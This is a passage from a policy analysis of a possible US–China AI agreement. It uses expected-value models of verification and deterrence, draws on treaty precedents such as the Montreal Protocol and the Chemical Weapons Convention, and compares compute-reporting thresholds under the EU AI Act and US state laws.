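### A rule for deciding whether to join

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency once listed four things that should affect how much verification a treaty needs: the hostility between the states, the risk from a violation, the ease of responding to one, and the treaty's political benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* makes a similar point and adds that cheating hardly matters in some unimportant agreements.

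Suppose a state values a kept agreement at +10 and no agreement at 0. If its rival cheats and the state finds out in time, the result is −2, because the state has wasted some effort but can still respond. If it doesn't find out in time, the result is −30. Let q be the probability that the rival cheats, and d the probability of detecting the cheating in time. The expected value of joining is

10(1 − q) + q[−2d − 30(1 − d)]

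which simplifies to 10 − 40q + 28qd. Joining beats having no agreement if this is above zero, or in other words if

d > (40q − 10) / 28q

A state that puts the chance of cheating at 30% therefore needs about a 24% chance of detecting it in time. At 60%, it needs about an 83% chance. If the chance of cheating is below 25%, the state should join even with no detection, because the likely benefits outweigh the risk. If the chance of cheating is above 83%, even perfect detection is not enough to justify joining.

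These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the loss from undetected cheating. The table shows the level of detection a state would need if that loss were 30, as above, or 100.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Detection needed if the loss is 30 | Detection needed if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 71% |
| 30% | 24% | 78% |
| 40% | 54% | 87% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
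| 60% | 83% | 95% |

Two governments could agree on how honest their rival is and still make opposite decisions about joining, because one expects a hidden training run to do little harm and the other expects it to be a disaster.

The assurance a state needs also depends on how it values having no agreement. The calculation sets that value at zero, but a state may expect an unrestrained race to be harmful. If it values the race at −5, the chance of detection it needs when the chance of cheating is 60% falls from about 83% to about 54%. A state that fears the race can therefore reasonably accept weaker verification than one that expects to win it.

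SIPRI calls the simplifying assumptions of such models "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. Nobody can measure the value of lower tension between two states, and officials do not know the probability that a rival will cheat. This is a fair objection to basing the decision on the calculation, but the calculation is still useful for finding out what someone must believe to support or oppose joining.

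### What would deter the rival

The calculation above treats the chance of cheating as fixed, but that chance should fall as detection improves. Suppose the rival gains 5 by keeping the agreement, gains 20 by cheating without getting caught, and loses 20 if it is caught. If d is the probability of detection, the expected value of cheating is 20(1 − d) − 20d, or 20 − 40d. The rival does better by complying when 5 > 20 − 40d, so a detection probability above 37.5% deters it.

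Now suppose a hidden run is worth 200 because it would give the rival a lasting lead. Cheating is then worth 200 − 220d, and deterring it requires a detection chance of about 89%. Alternatively, if the detection chance stayed at 37.5%, the penalty for getting caught would have to rise from 20 to 320.

This result depends on the size of the prize, which also affects the decision to join. Suppose monitors can detect 40% of hidden runs. If the prize is 20, a rival that reasons in this way will not cheat, and the state that joins gets the full +10. If the prize is 200, the same rival will cheat, and the state can expect −18.8 if it loses 30 when cheating goes undetected. With a prize that large, the loss would probably be much greater than 30. People who disagree about whether 40% is enough are therefore often disagreeing about how decisive a lead in AI would be.

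SIPRI describes a similar gap in the debate over nuclear tests. A government that wanted assurance might demand a 90% chance of detecting a secret test, but one that only wanted to deter its rival might be satisfied with 30%. Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so a detection method it doesn't know about will not deter it. Detection also becomes more likely as violations accumulate. If monitors have a 24% chance of finding any one hidden run, they have about a 56% chance of finding at least one of three, provided that the chances are independent. Monitoring at that level would discourage a programme that needed several runs, but it offers less protection if one is enough.

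### The case for talking but signing nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street Institute published a week before the Beijing summit, welcomes talks but warns against formal commitments. It argues that an agreement constrains the states that honour it and helps those that don't. Governments planned their fleets around the Washington Naval Treaty's limits for more than a decade. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, the others had navies designed for rules that Japan no longer followed. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it.

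R Street thinks AI combines both dangers, in that a state can easily leave an agreement and outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. Warships can be measured by tonnage, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. R Street therefore expects a high chance of cheating and a low chance of timely detection, and under the decision rule, a state should stay out on those assumptions. It would prefer something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped the two governments communicate in a crisis without limiting their weapons.

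This argument is strong against a cap on capabilities but weaker against the reporting duty in the reference case, which is based on computation instead of parameters and lets each state build whatever it likes. A state that honestly declared its runs would lose some secrecy, but it would not have to give up any models, even if its rival cheated. R Street's objection applies more strongly to the testing duty, because a state that tests carefully may release its models later and could not easily tell whether its rival was testing carelessly. R Street also worries that talks drift from small commitments to larger ones. A state that shared this worry would want to know how easily it could refuse the larger commitments.

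### Why access can expose secrets

A state may not get as much detection as its calculation requires, because the other state has to allow the access. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. As War on the Rocks summarises their account, a state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary complies, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures the inspecting state without endangering the inspected state. Often no such level exists, even when both states would be better off if they made an agreement and kept it.

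Suppose each state values a kept agreement at 10. Sharing computing records would let its rival detect 40% of hidden runs and would expose secrets worth 2, leaving a net gain of 8. Letting inspectors into data centres would raise detection to 85% but expose secrets worth 12, so an honest state would lose 2 by agreeing. The two states can therefore reach a deal if both accept 40% detection, but not if either insists on 83%, even if both are acting in good faith.

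In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could photograph each other's territory. SIPRI reports that senior American officials feared a surprise attack, which such flights would have made harder to prepare. But the United States already had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where those forces were, which the flights would have provided. The Soviet Union refused, and many observers believe that Washington expected it to.

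How severe the problem is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and visible from a distance, so a state can check them without learning much else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and an inspector who examines it may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. War on the Rocks places AI computing between the two. A large cluster of chips is a conspicuous industrial site, but to check the size of a run, an inspector might need to know how many chips the site has, how they connect and how heavily the operator uses them. That information would also show how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

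Better technology may not remove the conflict. War on the Rocks warns that software good enough to find a prohibited run in compliance records could also be used to work out a laboratory's development schedule from them. A state must also consider what a rival may be able to infer in ten years from the data the state hands over today.

Cryptography may let states check each other's compliance without exposing secrets. Lawfare describes techniques that would let one state run an agreed program on its private data and show its rival only the result, along with proof that it used the right program and data. For example, the rival could confirm that a run stayed within its declared size without seeing the model. According to War on the Rocks, whether filtering information this way would work against a determined government is conjecture.

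More inspection may not build trust. SIPRI recounts an experiment in which students supervised two workers, one of whom they could watch closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the students then had to choose which worker to watch more closely, almost all chose the one they had already been watching, apparently because they suspected that he worked only under supervision. A government that finds only compliance at the sites it inspects may similarly start to worry about the sites it does not inspect.

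### What states could verify now

The most optimistic proposal relies on people instead of new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could put inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of computer use, which most companies already keep for their own purposes. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the files for suspicious activity. To find projects outside the known companies, the two governments would compare the main chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that developers had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

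AI Frontiers argues that inspection would not reveal many more secrets, because AI companies already leak badly. Employees move between them, and foreign governments can hack their systems or bribe insiders. This may be true of some trade secrets, but stealing a secret takes effort and may fail, while an inspector with full access would learn it easily. The argument is also weaker for computing centres that serve the military or intelligence agencies. But AI Frontiers is discussing an agreement to slow AI development, with limits on particular kinds of research. Inspectors who only had to confirm the size of declared runs would need to see much less.

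Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in their University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would place special monitoring hardware in data centres and use a jointly trusted data centre to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military uses.

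These two views conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different levels of secrecy. AI Frontiers argues that states could verify an agreement now if they gave up most of their companies' secrecy. Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments could accept while keeping their secrets, and those methods need years of work. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier research fits both accounts. Inspectors could count chips and set up cameras almost immediately, but current chips are not protected well enough against tampering by a well-resourced state for governments to rely on what the chips report about themselves.

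*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks: checking that a rival's declared runs match their descriptions, that its known data centres are not doing anything undeclared, and that it has no hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent "layers" of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

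Baker and colleagues think that the layers involving people could provide some assurance with little preparation, although their effectiveness is unclear. For example, whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Violators could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, so it offers a plausible plan but doesn't measure how often violations would be detected.

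The value of combining layers depends on whether they are independent. Suppose each has a 40% chance of detecting a hidden run. One layer would be enough for the state that needed 24%. Three independent layers would have a combined chance of 78%, and four would have 87%, enough for the state that needed 83%. But the layers could fail together. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and three layers might then provide little more assurance than one.

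All these estimates give a state more assurance about the reporting duty than about the testing duty. Inspectors can count chips, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that a developer's own reports cannot replace such outside checks. According to MIRI, even if inspectors could be sure that they had the right model and that nobody had tampered with it, testing would still be difficult because the science of measuring what advanced models can do is at an early stage and lags behind the models.

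Chinese and Western researchers have begun to look for verification methods that their governments might accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a joint paper, examines how to turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that a state could check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, but says that putting them into practice will require more research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies concerned.

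The two governments could join an agreement before every method is mature. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that states build an initial, incomplete system, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. A state that thought its rival had a 30% chance of cheating could then join with the modest assurance that people and chip counts might provide. It would need an agreed right to demand more assurance, because the same level would no longer be enough if its estimate rose to 60%.

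## Who must join, and what each must show first

Once a government knows how much assurance it needs, it can write that into the treaty as entry conditions. Some conditions name or count the states that must join before the agreement binds anyone, so that no state restrains itself while its rivals carry on as before. Others may require an applicant to pass a reporting law, list its data centres or admit inspectors before it becomes a member. These protect the members from a country that signs without the will or the means to comply.

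The obvious group condition in the reference case is that the agreement binds neither rival until both have ratified it. Other countries matter later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A reporting agreement would not halt development, but the two rivals would have a similar worry about the next closest developer.

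### Why treaties wait for a minimum number of members

A country that restrains itself alone bears the full burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a minimum participation clause removes the risk of acting alone. A government can ratify early because it has no obligations under the treaty until enough others have ratified. The clause also helps coordinate states that would each join if they expected enough others to.

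Suppose ten similar states consider a treaty. Each state that complies loses 4 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A lone complier ends up 3 worse off, while ten compliers gain 6 each. But a state that stays out while the other nine comply gains 9, so it would rather stay out. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of 6, so it should join. But the threat to abandon the treaty if one state refuses is hard to believe, because the other nine could drop the requirement, go ahead without that state and still gain 5 each.

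### A number, a list or a share

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified, whichever states those were. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, when neither the United States nor Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had ratified. The approaching start date put pressure on both, since late joiners would have no seat on the first Executive Council. The United States and China ratified on the same day in April 1997, four days before the convention took effect, and Russia followed in November. The outcome was good, but the rule would have let the convention start without the United States and Russia, the two countries that mattered most.

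The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it. These states were chosen because they took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India objected to being listed without its consent and never signed. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, China signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is not in force because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications. Its monitoring network already operates and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but the right to on-site inspection begins only when the treaty takes effect.

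If an agreement takes effect only once every state on a list has ratified it, any one of those states can block it. If 44 states each had a 98% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 41%. With two states at 80% each, it would be 64%.

A treaty can also take effect only once its members account for a set share of the activity it regulates. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. For AI, suppose one rival has 60% of the world's AI chips, the other has 25% and everyone else has 15%. If the treaty required 80%, both rivals would have to join, and no third state could block it. But the parties would have to agree on how many chips each country had, which is one of the facts they would want to learn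 through the treaty. Naming the two rivals as required members is simpler. The treaty could then use a share of chips or a number of ratifications to decide when duties begin for other members.

### Trade limits on states that stay out

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. Members had to stop importing them from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect, and limits on exports followed. The Protocol made an exception for non-members that could show they were following its rules.

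In the example of the ten states, suppose each member's trade limits reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5. The table shows how this changes the choice of a state deciding whether to join.

| Other states already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out, no trade limits | Value of staying out, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
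| 9 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |

Staying out is always better for a state unless the treaty includes trade limits, which make joining better once seven others have joined. If the treaty also takes effect only after seven ratifications, no state can lose by ratifying, because it has no obligations if fewer than seven join and does better as a member if seven others are already in. Barrett stresses this combination of trade limits and a minimum number of members in his account of the Montreal Protocol.

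The history is more complicated than the table. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators that contained CFCs, joined in 1992, and the trade limits probably influenced it. But China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after members had agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and the fund may have mattered as much as the trade limits.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals only to one another. Three years after the treaty took effect, they also had to stop trading a second group of chemicals with non-members. The American chemical industry supported ratification and warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still stayed out, since trade limits put little pressure on a government that doesn't trade much or cares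 more about its weapons.

MIRI proposes similar measures for AI. Members would ban imports of AI services from outside the agreement, partly to stop foreign companies from undercutting members' companies by skipping safety work. They would deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would also get exclusive benefits, including use of the coalition's computing clusters. The founding states would pay for much of the early monitoring, because its cost could deter small countries from joining.

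These measures would work best on a medium-sized state that buys its chips abroad. They would work much less well on the United States or China, the two rivals in the reference case, because few countries could afford to cut off either market.

### Three ways to test an applicant

Members of an agreement can demand proof from a country before it joins. China applied to join the world trading system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after long negotiations over its tariffs and laws. Members also reviewed its conduct every year for eight years after it joined, with a final review to follow. Few governments would accept a 15-year wait for an agreement on AI.

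An agreement can also admit a state on its word and leave problems to be corrected later. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and should have had an inspection agreement in force within about 18 months. It took more than six years, and inspectors soon found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The declaration had gaps, and international investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again. Syria's early admission led to the removal of a large stockpile, but it also gave a dishonest government the standing of a member.

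Under staged entry, a country's duties and the proof it must provide increase together. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the Montreal Protocol's limits. Scher and colleagues outline one hypothetical staged route to their much stricter agreement, though they do not recommend that route. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the next stage, the two countries would exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems. They would also notify each other before training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.

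This second stage contains the reporting half of the reference case. Scher and colleagues see it as a step towards a ban on large training runs, and a government that wanted only the warning might object to that. The two states could meet this objection by making each stage a separate agreement, so that accepting one does not commit a government to the next.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

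*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed plan for testing applicants. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. Companies would deal with their own national regulators, and the organization would judge whether those regulators were doing their job.

Countries with advanced AI industries would first build regulators at home and help other countries do the same. A group of like-minded states would then set up the organisation, which would write minimum standards with the national regulators. It would certify a country after checking that the country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The standards might require licences for large training runs, the companies running them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres would have to refuse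 unlicensed customers.

Trade would give the certificate its value. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips and models to that country. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these trade limits to get a certificate. Normally, enforcement fails because each government waits for another to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule, enforcement would happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise a change in the rules.

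The plan draws on three existing systems:

- In aviation, a United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries decide whether to admit its aircraft. The US aviation regulator also makes its own assessments, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States.
- In shipping, a similar agency audits governments but has no enforcement powers. Ports can delay, detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short.
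- For money laundering, the Financial Action Task Force judges countries against 11 practical outcomes as well as the text of their laws, and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of those with weak controls.

In all three, an international body gathers and judges the evidence, and national governments apply the pressure. The money-laundering test is particularly useful for AI because a country could quickly copy a template reporting law without hiring anyone to enforce it.

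Trager and colleagues also propose that if a country could not afford a capable regulator, the organisation would monitor its companies at its government's request. The government would keep the power to punish them. A small country that hosts one large data centre could then qualify quickly.

The plan is weaker on the hardest parts of the reference case. It covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. The national regulator does the inspecting, which keeps industrial secrets inside the country, but a rival would have to rely on that regulator's word. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections to those done on lifts and doubted that people would trust a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift himself. Certification can show that a government is able to find hidden training runs by its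 companies, but it is much weaker evidence that the government isn't hiding one itself.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and that if one large market left, others could follow one after another. They suggest that a small group may have to start. That group would probably be the United States and its allies, and in that case China would have to meet conditions for joining that its rival had helped to write.

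### Tying chip imports to a certificate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes putting pressure on companies and countries by restricting their access to advanced chips. Governments would require companies to give notice of the largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report on large data centres and share safety test results. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run. An International AI Agency would check these national systems, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

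The plan depends on there being few chip makers. Belfield notes that each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips are also easier to stop at a border than software. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost eight years on 1,000 chips. A country that could not import more than 1,000 chips would be of little immediate concern, whether or not it joined.

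The plan has little force as a condition for the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. For China, it is closer to an offer. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so a certificate would be worth having only if the United States were willing to relax those limits in return. The offer will also lose value as China makes better chips, and China might not need it by the time the two governments have agreed on a standard and set up an agency.

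Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between the AI safety institutes of the United States and its allies. That may be the quickest way to build technical skill. But China did not belong to that network, and a government is unlikely to submit its laws to a body staffed by its rival's allies. China would need an equal share in writing the standard and choosing the assessors.

### Who is in charge once states have joined

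Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose first Executive Council would consist of the United States and China, each able to block any decision. The Council could add members and amend the treaty for everyone, while other states could only make recommendations. The two countries would have a reason to join because neither could be outvoted. Other countries would have much less reason, although only parties could own AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence.

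The terms for leaving also affect the decision to join. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, so that no member could use the agreement to prepare for a race and then withdraw. But a government that could never get its chips back would want far more proof before it joined. A reporting agreement can allow an easier exit, because when a state leaves, the other members lose only its future warnings.

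Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could not join as a state without a dispute with China. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar side agreement could cover its chip factories.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would also need both the United States and China as members. It would cover military as well as civilian models. Public AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models above it, and governments would have to pause development when an institute found the risk unacceptable. In practice, a member would need an institute good enough for other members to accept its results. China had no official national institute when the paper was written, although five Chinese institutions did similar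 work between them. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising inducements to join.

| Proposal | Who must be in | What an applicant must show | How members treat outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A small group can start | Adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them | Limits on AI products, and possibly on chips |
| Belfield | The states that control the chip supply | A certified national system | No advanced chips |
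| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Acceptance of chip monitoring and research limits | No AI chips, then sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The United States and China | Public audits of models, and oversight of computing power | Members share trade and other benefits |

China would have little reason to accept limits if developers in Britain or another close American ally remained free of them. The United States could therefore first reach an informal understanding with its allies, which takes less time than a treaty, and then negotiate with China for the whole group. This is a middle course between a two-state treaty and a large coalition. It works if the allies act more or less as one. If they don't, the United States and China would do better to conclude their own agreement and let others join later.

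### A state's record as evidence

MIRI argues that monitoring and the threat of punishment can replace trust in any such agreement. It is replying to a common objection, "China always breaks its word on international agreements!", but does not discuss China's record. Inspectors would track chips and watch how data centres use them, and MIRI expects governments that feared extinction to go to extreme lengths to stop a violator.

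How well this works depends on how many chips inspectors miss. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 high-end chips would escape monitoring. If one country could gather them in one place, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the rate used above would take 289 days on 10,000 chips but less than six days on 500,000. If the number missed were near the upper end, monitoring could not replace trust, so a state's record would still matter.

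China's record of complying with trade rulings and agreements is mixed. It has usually changed its laws after losing a case at the WTO. In 2014 it lost a dispute over its limits on exports of rare earth metals, and it dropped its quotas the next year. In other cases it formally complied but then moved slowly. The WTO ruled against its restrictions on foreign payment card companies in 2012, but American Express could not process domestic payments until 2020. Under a trade deal with the first Trump administration, China promised to buy $200 billion of additional American goods and services over 2020 and 2021. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought less than 60% of the total it had promised, and none of the additional $200 billion. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall.

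China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme before it joined the NPT in 1992. A Chinese company sold Pakistan parts for uranium centrifuges a few years after that, although China later tightened its export controls. China has opened some civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA and admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The US State Department has said it cannot certify that China fully complies with that convention, because of research that might have military uses. A rival's accusation is weak evidence, but inspectors who see only declared sites can't refute it.

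The United States would also have difficulty with this test. It promised to destroy its chemical weapons by 2007, got an extension to 2012 and finished in 2023, although it did so openly and under inspection. It lost a WTO case over online gambling to Antigua and never fully complied. It also blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Because that deal was a political commitment rather than a ratified treaty, the next president could drop it.

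These examples are too few and too varied to support a score, but they suggest that the two countries have different worries. A Chinese negotiator might fear that the United States will abandon its promise after an election, while an American one might fear that China will comply with the wording and conceal the rest. Entry conditions could address both fears. China could ask Congress to put the reporting duty into law before the agreement takes effect, and the United States could ask for early access to Chinese data centres.

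A clean record under easy treaties also proves little, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is a cheat. If cheating on past treaties was rarely worthwhile, so that an honest state would have a good record 90% of the time and a cheat 60% of the time, a good record lowers the estimate only to about 31%. If the treaties had been so demanding that a cheat would have had a good record only 20% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 13%. Both countries' records are most informative for agreements that required them to give something up, and their records on those are mixed.

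### Regulators that take orders

An entry standard might require an independent regulator. China could hardly meet it, since its regulators answer to ministries and to the Communist Party. The United States might have trouble too. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies that Congress had set up as independent to submit their major rules to the White House for review.

A regulator can be independent of the companies it supervises without being independent of the government. Independence from companies matters when a developer hides a training run from its own country. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in the Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials could protect a prized AI company in the same way. A regulator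 with direct orders from national leaders might be better able to stop them than one that is independent of the government but has few allies.

If a government itself wants to cheat, even an independent national regulator offers little protection, because the state can keep a secret programme outside the regulator's reach. A rival therefore needs outside evidence, whatever that government's political system. China's nuclear industry already works roughly this way, with national regulators that answer to the state and international inspectors at selected plants.

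A reasonable standard would judge regulators by their results. It could require a regulator to show that it had found every large data centre in a sample chosen by outsiders, had visited those sites without warning and had penalised at least some offenders. A Chinese regulator could meet this standard even if an American one did not.

### When strict proof keeps out the states that matter

The states with the most dangerous AI programmes have the most secrets to protect and the least need for certification. A strict entry test is therefore likely to exclude the two states the agreement most needs as members, and to admit countries that could not have trained a dangerous model.

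Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of joining under a modest test and a 30% chance under a strict one. The strict test is the better choice only if it makes the rival's membership at least 2.7 times as valuable. It could do so if membership under the modest test were worth almost nothing because the rival would probably hide its most important training runs. Under the decision rule in the previous section, that membership could even have negative value if undetected cheating did enough harm.

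The case for a modest test is fairly strong for a reporting duty. Even an incomplete set of declarations gives the other side some information and specific statements to check. Syria's false declaration still led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The case is weaker for the testing duty, because an honest state would lose more if its rival cheated.

The conditions can differ by country. Members could require certification from states that need imported chips, since those states have good reason to accept it and the agreement could survive without any one of them. The two rivals could skip certification and instead exchange proof in matched steps, so that neither reveals much before the other does.

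Countries can test verification methods before a treaty takes effect, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear testing. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited the size of underground tests, but the United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure one explosion. These trials showed both sides that the method worked. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Before an AI agreement bound either of them, the United States and China could each declare one ordinary commercial training run and let the other try to confirm its size.

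## Setting the duty to report training runs

Before the United States and China could exchange even one trial declaration, they would have to agree on which training runs need a declaration, when it is due, what it contains, who receives it, and how a company corrects a mistake. Existing laws and treaty drafts differ on these points, and terms that suit a domestic regulator may not suit a rival government.

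### Estimating the size of a run

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for estimating training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text). The computer needs about two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

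6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, let companies use either this formula or the hardware method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run and the speed the chips actually achieve. An H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 53 days.

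The formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) can overestimate the total when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues report. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. Two governments would need to agree on which parameter count to use.

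### Where existing rules draw the line

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run exceeds that threshold, so its developer would have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The developer could argue that its model is an exception, but its duties would continue while the Commission considered the case. In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for these models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August.

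The same run is well below the 10²⁶ threshold in US state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models above that threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They do not have to declare a run in advance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain powers to check their claims. A year after the law passed, California still has to decide which companies to cover and how much detail to demand. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same computation and revenue thresholds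 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

A proposed federal rule came closer to the reference case. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter and include runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

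MIRI's treaty draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. States would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and ban larger ones, so the example run would be 18 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they do not expect models trained below it with current methods to be dangerous. They chose 10²² because reaching it would take 16 H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists would be unlikely to do so by accident. The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that exists when the agreement starts. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

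| Rule | Line in FLOP | When the developer or state reports | Who receives the report | The run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the line | European Commission | Developer must notify |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | At release, and after serious incidents | The public and a state office | Below the line |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | At release, and after serious incidents | The public and a state office | Below the line |
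| US federal proposal of 2024, never in force | 10²⁶ | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Commerce Department | Below the line |
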